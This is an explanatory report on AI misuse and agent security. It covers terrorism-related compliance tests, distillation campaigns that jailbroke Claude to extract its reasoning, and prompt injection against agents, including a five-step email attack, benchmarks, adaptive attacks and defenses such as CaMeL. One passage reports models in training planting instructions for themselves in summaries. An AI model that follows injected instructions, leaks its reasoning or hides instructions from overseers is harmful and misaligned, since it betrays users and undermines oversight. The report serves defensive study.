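Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works to stop terrorists from exploiting technology, tested how much help a user could get without any jailbreak. Its pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each test was a single question and answer, and the testers did not retry after a refusal. Some requests included a harmful purpose, some a harmless one such as research, and some no purpose at all.

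Models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose. When the testers instead gave research as the reason and changed nothing else, compliance rose to 42%. Some real researchers need such answers, so the 42% isn't purely a failure rate, but a terrorist can also falsely claim to be doing research.

The pilot also included two open-weight models that other people had altered to remove their refusals, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. A user posing as a researcher got a little under half as many answers from the average model as they could get from an altered model without posing.

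Refusals depended heavily on the subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. In 15% of all responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. About a third of responses gave real help that an ordinary search would not have found.

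Whether a model was closed or open-weight didn't determine how safe it was in the pilot. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, and China's MiniMax was close behind. The pilot tested only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has identified, and longer conversations would probably have produced more failures.

The organization has also counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help. They involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. Some of the attackers would have managed without AI, so the link doesn't mean that AI caused those deaths. The count also doesn't separate people who used a jailbreak from those who simply asked.

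### Copying a model through its answers

Some companies permit distillation of their models, but Anthropic says that in 2026 seven Chinese AI developers used networks of fake accounts and stolen keys to train their own models on Claude's answers. It published counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
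| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Not every exchange produced new training data. Z.ai used many to clean up answers it had already collected, and Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and returned its replies as their own. Anthropic, which competes with all these companies, identified them from its own records and expresses high confidence in the attributions.

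The companies got Claude's answers and some of its reasoning, but not its weights. Claude normally gives users only a summary of its reasoning, partly to make copying harder. One developer sent over 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract the full reasoning. Most failed, but the developer then used the methods that worked in a much larger campaign.

Unlike the hackers who gave excuses, this developer searched systematically for a jailbreak. The search took little extra effort, since 12,000 trial requests would add only 0.4% to a campaign of 3 million exchanges. To make such a search not worthwhile, the defender would have to block the successful methods before the attacker could use them many times.

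In a smaller attempt of this kind, someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems detected the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning.

Jailbreak resistance made a clearer difference when Z.ai wanted training data on hacking for GLM-5.3. It first tried to get the data from Fable, but gave up because Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards kept dangerous answers from a rival, but a developer that can choose among several leading models needs only one with weak safeguards.

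Classifiers that block dangerous answers also leave most of the useful material available. Anthropic's experiments suggest that copying a strong model's general reasoning can help another model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even if few of the copied answers concern those subjects. To prevent this, a company has to identify the copiers and cut them off, which is difficult. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fake accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another group.

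### Trying to get the model itself

Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have the original rather than an imitation, and could remove its safeguards, as with any downloaded model.

Google reported in February that its analysts saw no direct attacks on leading AI models by the state hacking groups and influence operations they tracked in 2025. The closest attempt Anthropic describes was in 2026, by a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously stolen data from hotel booking companies. The criminal used prompt injection against a company that supplies AI services and took its API keys for several developers' models. A later campaign attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

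The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. The stolen keys belonged to Anthropic's customers, and the company says the criminal never got into its own systems. Unlike stolen weights, stolen keys stop working once the owner or the developer cancels them.

### What these records leave out

AI companies can investigate only the people who use their own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that attackers increasingly seemed to use several models, and its 2026 report of the same title describes a Chinese influence operator who did so. Each company may therefore see only a harmless-looking part of an operation. In May 2026, Google described criminals who had a working exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Google's analysts were highly confident that the criminals had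 used AI to find the flaw and write the exploit. The analysts did not believe the model was Gemini, but they could not identify it.

Axios reports that the attackers in the Cisco Talos study mostly used closed models. But the researchers had gathered logs left by programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, a method that naturally finds people who use closed models. It reveals little about how many others had already switched to open-weight models, which create no records at any AI company when run at home.

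Investigators are also more likely to catch careless attackers. The hacker in the OALABS case used a stolen AI agent to edit a résumé with his full name on it. A more careful person might have used an advanced jailbreak and deleted the evidence, so technical jailbreaks may be more common than they are in these logs. Anthropic's cases have a different bias. The company chose the most notable and novel ones, so nobody can use them to work out what share of attackers lie, steal accounts or use jailbreaks.

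The largest gap in the documented cases is the people who gave up. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to help them break into companies, and 900 stop trying after a refusal. The other 100 make up an excuse and succeed. Researchers who study those 100 break-ins will find that a simple excuse worked every time, although the safeguard stopped 90% of the people who tried. They would find the same thing if only 100 people had tried and the safeguard had stopped nobody.

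Companies could help by publishing how many accounts stop making harmful requests after a refusal. Even then, they wouldn't know how many of those users gave up on the crime and how many took the request to another model.

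## Agents that read untrusted content: resistance inside the model

A criminal who is refused hacking advice can ask another model, but someone who wants to get into a particular person's inbox through that person's agent can't switch models. Vetting and banning users doesn't help, because the agent's user is honest and the attacker may have no account with the developer. The case for input robustness is therefore stronger for these agents than for chatbots.

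Developers' misuse safeguards give little protection against prompt injection. They screen for dangerous subjects such as nerve agents or ransomware, but an injected instruction usually calls for something users ask their agents to do every day, like sending a file or paying a bill. The action is harmful only because the request came from a stranger, so the model has to work out who gave the instruction.

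### How an injected instruction reaches an agent

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document in which the company reports its tests of the model, gives the example of an assistant that reads email. Such an attack has five steps:

1. The attacker sends the user an email with hidden text that tells the assistant to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address.
2. The user, who hasn't noticed the text, asks the assistant to summarize the inbox.
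3. The software that connects the model to the mailbox fetches the emails and adds them to the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it writes. The context already contains the developer's instructions and the user's request.
4. The model chooses its next action. If it takes the hidden text for a request, it writes a command to forward the messages.
5. The software carries out the command, because the user has allowed the assistant to send mail. The model then writes the summary, and the user may see nothing odd in it.

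The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing anything about them. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that an attack may not require the user to type anything. An assistant that sorts new mail automatically would read the hidden text without being asked. Zhou and colleagues note that, besides theft, an attacker might want to distort the agent's answers or run up its owner's bill.

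If the agent keeps notes, an injected instruction can affect later conversations too. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July. One attack poisoned an agent's memory, and another worked on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. An agent's notes can cause trouble even without an outside attacker. Willison discusses a report in which OpenAI caught models in training planting instructions for themselves in the summaries that agents write when they run short of space.

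### Why a model can't simply ignore instructions in an email

Websites once had a similar problem with databases. A visitor could type part of a database command into a form, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, because they receive everything as one sequence of tokens. Zhou and colleagues therefore regard prompt injection as inherent in how people use these models.

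A developer can add markers to show where an email begins and ends. But the markers are tokens, like the email itself, and the model has only learned from examples to give the text between them less authority. It usually does, but this isn't guaranteed.

Users also want agents to act on what they read. Someone might ask an agent to pay the invoices in an inbox, or to install a program by following the steps on a web page. An agent that ignored every outside instruction would be useless for either task. It has to judge whether each instruction serves the user's purpose, and an attacker can write one that appears to. So an agent could make a mistake even if it knew who had written each sentence. A false invoice, which fools people too, may contain no instruction.

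### Training models to resist, and detectors

Developers have three main ways to make the model itself more resistant. One, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, is to train the model to follow a ranking of instruction sources, with outside content below the developer and the user. The training examples include conflicts between these sources. A user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to write a poem instead, and the correct response is the summary. The model learns to treat text from low-ranked sources as information rather than as instructions.

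This works better between developers and users than for outside content. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for a model released in October. GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive through outside content. The attacks in the two tests differ, so the gap is only a rough guide, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist because an agent is supposed to let web pages and emails influence what it does.

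In adversarial training, the developer attacks its own model and trains it on the results. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how the company had an automated system write injections aimed at sensitive information, then trained Gemini to ignore them and carry on with the user's original request. According to SecurityWeek, one automated attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The training didn't noticeably harm the model's ordinary work, but criminals can still easily make use of an attack that succeeds about half the time.

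Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research from November in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Thousands of successful attacks may be mostly one attack repeated with small changes, so a model trained on them may learn little about any other.

The third defense is a detector, which examines outside content before the model acts on it. Google uses classifiers for this, alongside measures such as asking the user to confirm an action. Anthropic uses probes, which check a model's internal numbers and take little compute. Its classifiers for dangerous topics now rely on the same kind of check. A detector's task is simpler than the agent's because it doesn't include carrying out the user's request. But the detector still has to interpret text that an attacker wrote, and it may flag harmless text that resembles an attack,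 such as an article about prompt injection.

### How researchers measure success

A widely used test is AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs published in 2024. It simulates software an office worker might use, including email, a bank account and a travel booking site. It has 97 ordinary tasks for the agent and 629 security tests, each of which combines a task with an attacker's goal. After each test, a program checks what actually happened, for example whether money left the account.

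AgentDojo produces three figures:

- the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it;
- the share it completes correctly while under attack;
- the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal, or attack success rate.

The first two figures are needed because an agent that refused every task would have an attack success rate of zero. A defense is useful only if it lowers the attack success rate without lowering the first figure much.

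The attack success rate depends heavily on which attacks are tested. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* argues that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is, so the company makes its test attacks as strong as it can. It then tries each one on varied conversations that the attacker hasn't seen. This is realistic, since a criminal who emails a stranger doesn't know what that person has discussed with an assistant.

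### Defenses retested against attackers who adapt

Many researchers had tested their defenses only against a fixed set of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), a team that included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind retested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team also held a competition with more than 500 human participants, who beat every defense they faced.

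These attackers had advantages that criminals often lack, including many attempts and detailed knowledge of the target, so nine in ten real attacks wouldn't necessarily work. The study does show that the low rates in the original papers resulted mostly from the choice of attacks, so a developer who reports a rate near zero has to explain how hard the attackers tried.

### Injection rates in 2026

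The largest public measurements come from competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on one in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, trying to make an agent do something harmful without its user noticing. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts. That average includes everyone's failed experiments, so a skilled participant with a proven method would do better.

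Gray Swan repeats the competition because the results go out of date. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Gray Swan also turns the best attacks into a benchmark. For the version in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card, it chose 1,804 attacks that worked on many models, covering 37 scenarios. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded at least once within a given number of attempts.

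| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their injection detectors. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic left out models that the competitors had attacked directly, because attacks designed for a particular model tend to work better on it.

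Rates also rise as attackers find new methods. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of this benchmark. On the later version, with 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios, the same model's rate was 4.8%.

The results are much worse when the attacker can practice. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each one. Anthropic published results for its models with and without its detectors. The figures below are for models using extended reasoning.

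| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no detector | Attempts that succeeded, with detector | Scenarios broken at least once, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

Fable 5.1's attack success rate is 0.1% in one test and 57% in another. Anthropic considers the second test far easier for attackers than real life, where criminals usually don't know exactly what their target will be doing and risk discovery with each attempt. The first test probably understates the risk because it uses attacks that people devised for other models. The risk to a real user is between the two and depends on how much the attacker can find out in advance.

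The high rate for Fable 5.1 comes entirely from responses by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier flags a request as possible misuse. This happened with about 64% of the requests in the test. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though these may have contained weaker attacks, since the classifier doesn't select requests at random. On this evidence, a safeguard against misuse exposed honest programmers to prompt injection by moving their work to a more vulnerable model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers affect one another.

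Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking have become much better at resisting prompt injection. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In the later test of Fable 5.1, only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, in two of 14 scenarios. The injection detector did not change that result.

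Anthropic also tested agents that browse the web, in 110 scenarios with ten attempts at each. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64% of the time without safeguards and never with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which also check the agent's actions. The testers had developed these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to Fable 5.1.

Resistance has continued to improve in newer, cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*). This matters because a business may well choose a cheap model to read thousands of emails. Sonnet 5's result in the coding test also shows that the most capable model isn't always the most resistant.

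### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Greenblatt's formula for monitoring also applies to repeated injections, but here it favors the attacker, who has to fool the agent only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 100, the attacker fails every time with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and so succeeds at least once with probability of about 63%. At the 2.87% failure rate reported for GPT-6 Sol, the probability of at least one success would be about 95%.

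If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. Cutting p from 1% to 0.1% raises that average from 100 to 1,000. The increase is a large obstacle if each attempt takes an hour or risks exposing the attacker, but a small one if each is an email that costs almost nothing to send.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. If they were, a 17.8% success rate per attempt against Opus 4.6 would mean that attacks succeeded 86% of the time within ten attempts and almost always within 200. The measured figure after 200 was 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. The formula therefore overstates the danger to users in the hard scenarios and understates it in the easy ones.

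The same applies to many victims who use the same model. Suppose an attacker emails 1,000 people, and the average success rate is 0.1%. If each agent fails independently, the attacker can expect one victim. But the average could also be 0.1% because one email in 1,000 works on every agent and the rest work on none. In that case, an attacker who can find that email before sending anything will get all 1,000 victims.

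### Whether the agent is the easiest target

Making an agent more robust stops helping once its user is easier to fool. Suppose a phishing email fools an employee once in 50 attempts and a prompt injection fools the employee's agent once in 1,000. A criminal who can get the same thing either way will choose phishing, and lowering the injection's success rate to one in 10,000 won't change that. But if the injection works once in ten attempts, the agent is the easier target, and making it more robust protects the company.

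Fable 5.1 may be harder to fool than many people when the attacks are known, but it did much worse against an attacker who had practiced on the same scenarios. Injection also has some advantages over phishing for an attacker. Employees delete most junk mail unread, while an agent may read all of it. Someone who clicks on a bad link may also realize the mistake and report it, whereas the user of an agent hit by an injection might never learn that anything happened.

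### Real incidents

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud computing business was caught in December 2026 sending AI agents prompts that asked for data from their users' machines and for the agents' own operating instructions. The company was doing this to combat abuse of its services, and said it would stop. An agent that trusted messages from well-known companies would have had no reason to be wary of these prompts.

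Prompt injection had more serious consequences in the case of the Russian-speaking criminal, who used it to steal an AI supplier's API keys.

Most of the other well-known examples are demonstrations. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. In 2025, researchers showed that a single email could make Copilot leak private data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

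Few cases of actual harm are publicly documented compared with how often researchers' attacks succeed. Criminals may still find phishing easier, or many victims may not have noticed the attacks. But Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents.

### When the agent runs on an open-weight model

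An attacker who downloads the model behind someone's agent still can't change the victim's copy, so robustness protects users of open-weight agents as well.

Downloading a model lets an attacker practice in private. If 1% of injections succeed, the attacker might try 100 on the downloaded copy and send the victim only the one that worked, without anyone seeing the 99 failures. An attacker can also practice on a closed model through an ordinary account, but the provider may notice the attempts and use them to improve its detectors. Practice doesn't guarantee success in either case, because the victim's agent may have different instructions and tools.

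Attacks that work on one model don't always work on another. After Gray Swan's competition, the organizers published 95 successful attacks on Qwen, Alibaba's family of mostly open-weight models. They chose only attacks that hadn't worked on any closed model in the competition, so the number doesn't measure how often attacks carry over. Many do carry over, including the 1,804 in the benchmark, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. The organizers gave developers the attacks on their own models privately, so for now anyone can look up the attacks on Qwen but not the ones on closed models.

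People who run an open-weight agent also have to supply the protection that a closed model's developer can provide. In the coding test, Anthropic's detector cut successful attacks on Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, and the company can update that detector for all its customers at once. A business running its own copy of a model has to find, run and update a detector itself.

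## Agents that read untrusted content: limits on what they can do

Training and detectors make an injection less likely to work, but an attacker who can keep sending emails needs only one success. Some security researchers therefore want developers to assume that an injection will eventually succeed, and to build agents that can't do much harm when it does. If developers can do this, input robustness would matter much less, because limits outside the model would protect the user even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

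In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, because databases enforce a separation between commands and data that training a language model can only imitate. A "confused deputy" is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can usually fix the flaw that allows this, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable".

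On this view, developers should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and restrict those tools with ordinary software rather than another model. David C endorses the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the powers its user would give a stranger. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

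Robustness and limits reduce different parts of the expected loss. If an injection succeeds with probability p and costs the user L when it does, the expected loss per attempt is

p × L.

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of making the agent pay the attacker $10,000, the expected loss is $100 per attempt. A more robust model that cut the chance to 0.01% would reduce the expected loss to $1, and so would a $100 limit on payments. But over 100,000 attempts, the more robust model would still make about ten payments, totaling about $100,000, while a $100 limit on total payments would keep the loss to $100 at most. The limit has to cover the total because an attacker could get around a limit on each payment by asking for many.

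### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent collect the private data and send it out. Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely. Many companies sell filters and claim they catch 95% of attacks, but he considers that a failing grade because attackers will look for the other 5%.

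An agent that lacks any one of the three abilities can't leak data in this way. Willison argues in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, a collection of his notes, that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful. Removing it takes more than turning off email, because an agent can also leak data by loading an image or offering the user a link to click.

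The trifecta describes theft, but an attacker who wants the agent to delete files doesn't need any data back. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this kind of damage as well. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
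- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

Meta applies the rule to an assistant that manages an inbox. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or have a person check each draft unless the recipient is trusted. A business that hears from new customers every day could hardly accept the first restriction, and the second would keep the assistant out of the inbox it is supposed to manage. That leaves the third, which interrupts the user whenever the recipient is new.

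An agent can also change its properties during a session. It might research a topic on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. An injection from the web could still distort the agent's work, but couldn't make it send the files anywhere.

### How CaMeL handles an email

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, divides these abilities among the parts of an agent. It builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023, in which a "privileged" model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a "quarantined" model reads the text but has no tools.

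Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
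2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the email and attaches labels that record where the text came from and who may see it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an email address. The privileged model never sees the email or the address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as something derived from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the label against a policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

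Suppose the email contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The program has no step that forwards the inbox, and the quarantined model can't add one. A subtler injection could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address in place of Bob's. Willison's original design would then have sent the reminder to the attacker, a flaw he learned of from the CaMeL paper. CaMeL labels the address as coming from an email, so the policy can stop the message.

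If the policies are right, CaMeL's guarantee therefore covers which actions the agent takes and where data may go, but not whether the data is true. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, concludes that an injection can't add an action to a two-model agent's plan but can make the plan use a wrong answer. It also finds that labels tracking only the data don't protect every plan. For instance, if an agent chooses which of two messages to send based on a private note, someone who sees which message arrived learns something about the note, even though none of its text was sent.

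Somebody also has to write and update the policies. Willison doubts that ordinary users will manage this, because he still finds such settings hard to get right after two decades of working on application security.

### What the protection costs

Agents complete far fewer tasks with CaMeL. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a rival design, tested CaMeL with two closed models on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on the same tasks with 15 open-weight models, most of them small.

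| Agent's model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 42.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 46.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of 15 open-weight models | 59.4% | 24.9% | 16.7% | 0.1% |

The completion rates are for runs without an attack. With Sonnet 4.5, CaMeL nearly halved the number of completed tasks and stopped no additional attacks, because the model resisted them all without it. But these were well-known attacks that didn't adapt to the model, and CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the testers chose. The *Trident* figures may understate how useful CaMeL is, because a run ended whenever the policy blocked an action, and a real user could have approved some of those actions.

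The open-weight results show that the guarantee holds even when the model is weak. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them on one model with 2.6 billion parameters. When a model was too weak to write a working program, the agent usually failed to do the task rather than doing what the attacker wanted. One model produced no working program in 68% of its runs. Repeated repairs also raised CaMeL's token use to about 94,000 per task, compared with 28,000 for an unprotected agent. Xu and colleagues also tested Progent, which has the agent's own model write the rules for what the agent may do. It completed 43.8% of tasks but let 676 attacks through.

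Fixing the plan in advance may provide most of CaMeL's protection on such tests, and the labels may cause most of the reduction in completed tasks. *SPA* (2026) describes another agent that plans before it reads anything. Without labels, it completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks, and four of 949 attacks succeeded. Turning on the labels stopped those four attacks but reduced completion to 29%, usually because a check blocked the agent from using untrusted text in a sensitive action. This comparison probably understates how much labels help, since an attacker who knew the plan was fixed would try to change an address or an amount in it.

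Labels can also mean fewer interruptions for users, because the agent asks for approval only when untrusted data could affect a sensitive action. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents with labels completed as many tasks as one without them and asked for human help 1.5 to 2.6 times less often.

### Simpler limits

A developer can get part of this protection with a much simpler system. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that any general-purpose agent can guarantee this with current models, so they recommend agents built for particular jobs. The table compares some of their patterns with two more general precautions, narrow permissions and human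 approval.

| Limit | Example | What an injection can still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu of actions | A shop's chatbot can only look up an order or open a settings page | Almost nothing, if the model never reads the results | Any request the developer didn't foresee |
| Fixed plan | An assistant decides to read the calendar and email the boss before it opens the calendar | Change what the email says | Tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent finds |
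| Separate processes | An isolated model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice | Give a wrong answer about its own file | Work that needs free text or a view of all the files together |
| Narrow permissions | An agent can read mail but not delete it | Misuse the permissions the agent does have | Tasks that turn out to need another permission |
| Human approval | A person confirms each payment | Anything the person approves by mistake | Time, and the chance to leave the agent alone |

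*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) isolates the effect of narrow permissions. The researchers ran an agent on seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and gave it access only to the functions each task required. Fewer attacks succeeded, even though the model received the same instructions and list of functions as before, so the drop came from what the kernel blocked rather than from a change in the model's behavior.

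Permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an agent allowed only to find and move files could put private ones on a public drive. Xu and colleagues' stricter design, CapLite, commits to its actions before reading anything, and it accepts a recipient, amount or destination only if the user stated it in the request or confirms it. No attack on its actions succeeded on any of the 15 models, and it used fewer tokens than the unprotected agent. But it completed only 28% of tasks, partly because a plan fixed in advance can't respond to what the agent reads.

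The loss is especially large for programmers. The safest coding agent that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider never reads outside code or documentation directly. Instead, a quarantined model converts them into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most. An injection is unlikely to survive the conversion, which also removes the explanations and examples programmers rely on to use unfamiliar code.

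### Why approval fails through habit

Human approval is a limited safeguard where no fixed rule fits, because people stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably safe, so Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run.

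Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and that rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most developers, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing manual approval. Even so, manual approval missed about six of every seven obvious dangers in this test, so it would be weak protection against an attacker who disguises them.

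People seem to pay more attention to rarer and more meaningful decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may therefore review an agent's actions more carefully if it groups them into a plan. But even a careful reader can't see some harms. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an email can carry stolen data in characters that don't appear on the screen.

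### What products use in 2026

Large companies have adopted parts of these designs, though usually without the full guarantee. Google's Chrome browser has an agent that can click and type on websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, partly inspired by CaMeL, that checks each proposed action against the user's goal. This "critic" sees a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. Chrome also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task, and the agent is meant to pause for the user before purchases, messages and other important steps. The design has separate lists for sites the agent may read and sites where it may also act, but the first version used a single list. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) still presented the critic, the site limits and human approval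 as the core of Chrome's protection.

Unlike CaMeL's planner, Chrome's main model reads the page before it decides what to do. This lets the agent respond to what it finds, but Google also has to scan pages for injections and train the model to resist them. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports an attack in which one website stole data from another through the agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser. The researchers found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet also met the conditions for this attack, provided an injection succeeded.

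OpenAI offers a stricter, optional setting that removes most of ChatGPT's ability to send data out, which is one part of the trifecta. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that the setting limits ChatGPT to stored copies of web pages and turns off features including deep research and agent mode. An injection can still make an answer wrong. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes Lockdown Mode as unnecessary for most users. Willison welcomed the setting in June 2026, but inferred from it that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't reliably stop a determined data thief.

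Anthropic has relied more on AI checks. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for most Claude Code subscribers, and in late October it began extending it to most other Claude apps. A classifier reviews each action in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive or would send data somewhere unsafe. This avoids the problem of users approving actions out of habit, but an attacker can try to fool the classifier, which is also a model.

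Fixed limits have also failed when designers overlooked a way for data to leave. Willison describes three demonstrations from 2026. In January, researchers got files out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, although it could contact only approved addresses. In May, others found that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could leak files through messages to the user's own inbox. In July, a researcher got Claude's chat service to reveal a user's name, home city and employer, although it restricted which pages it could open. Anthropic then closed that gap.

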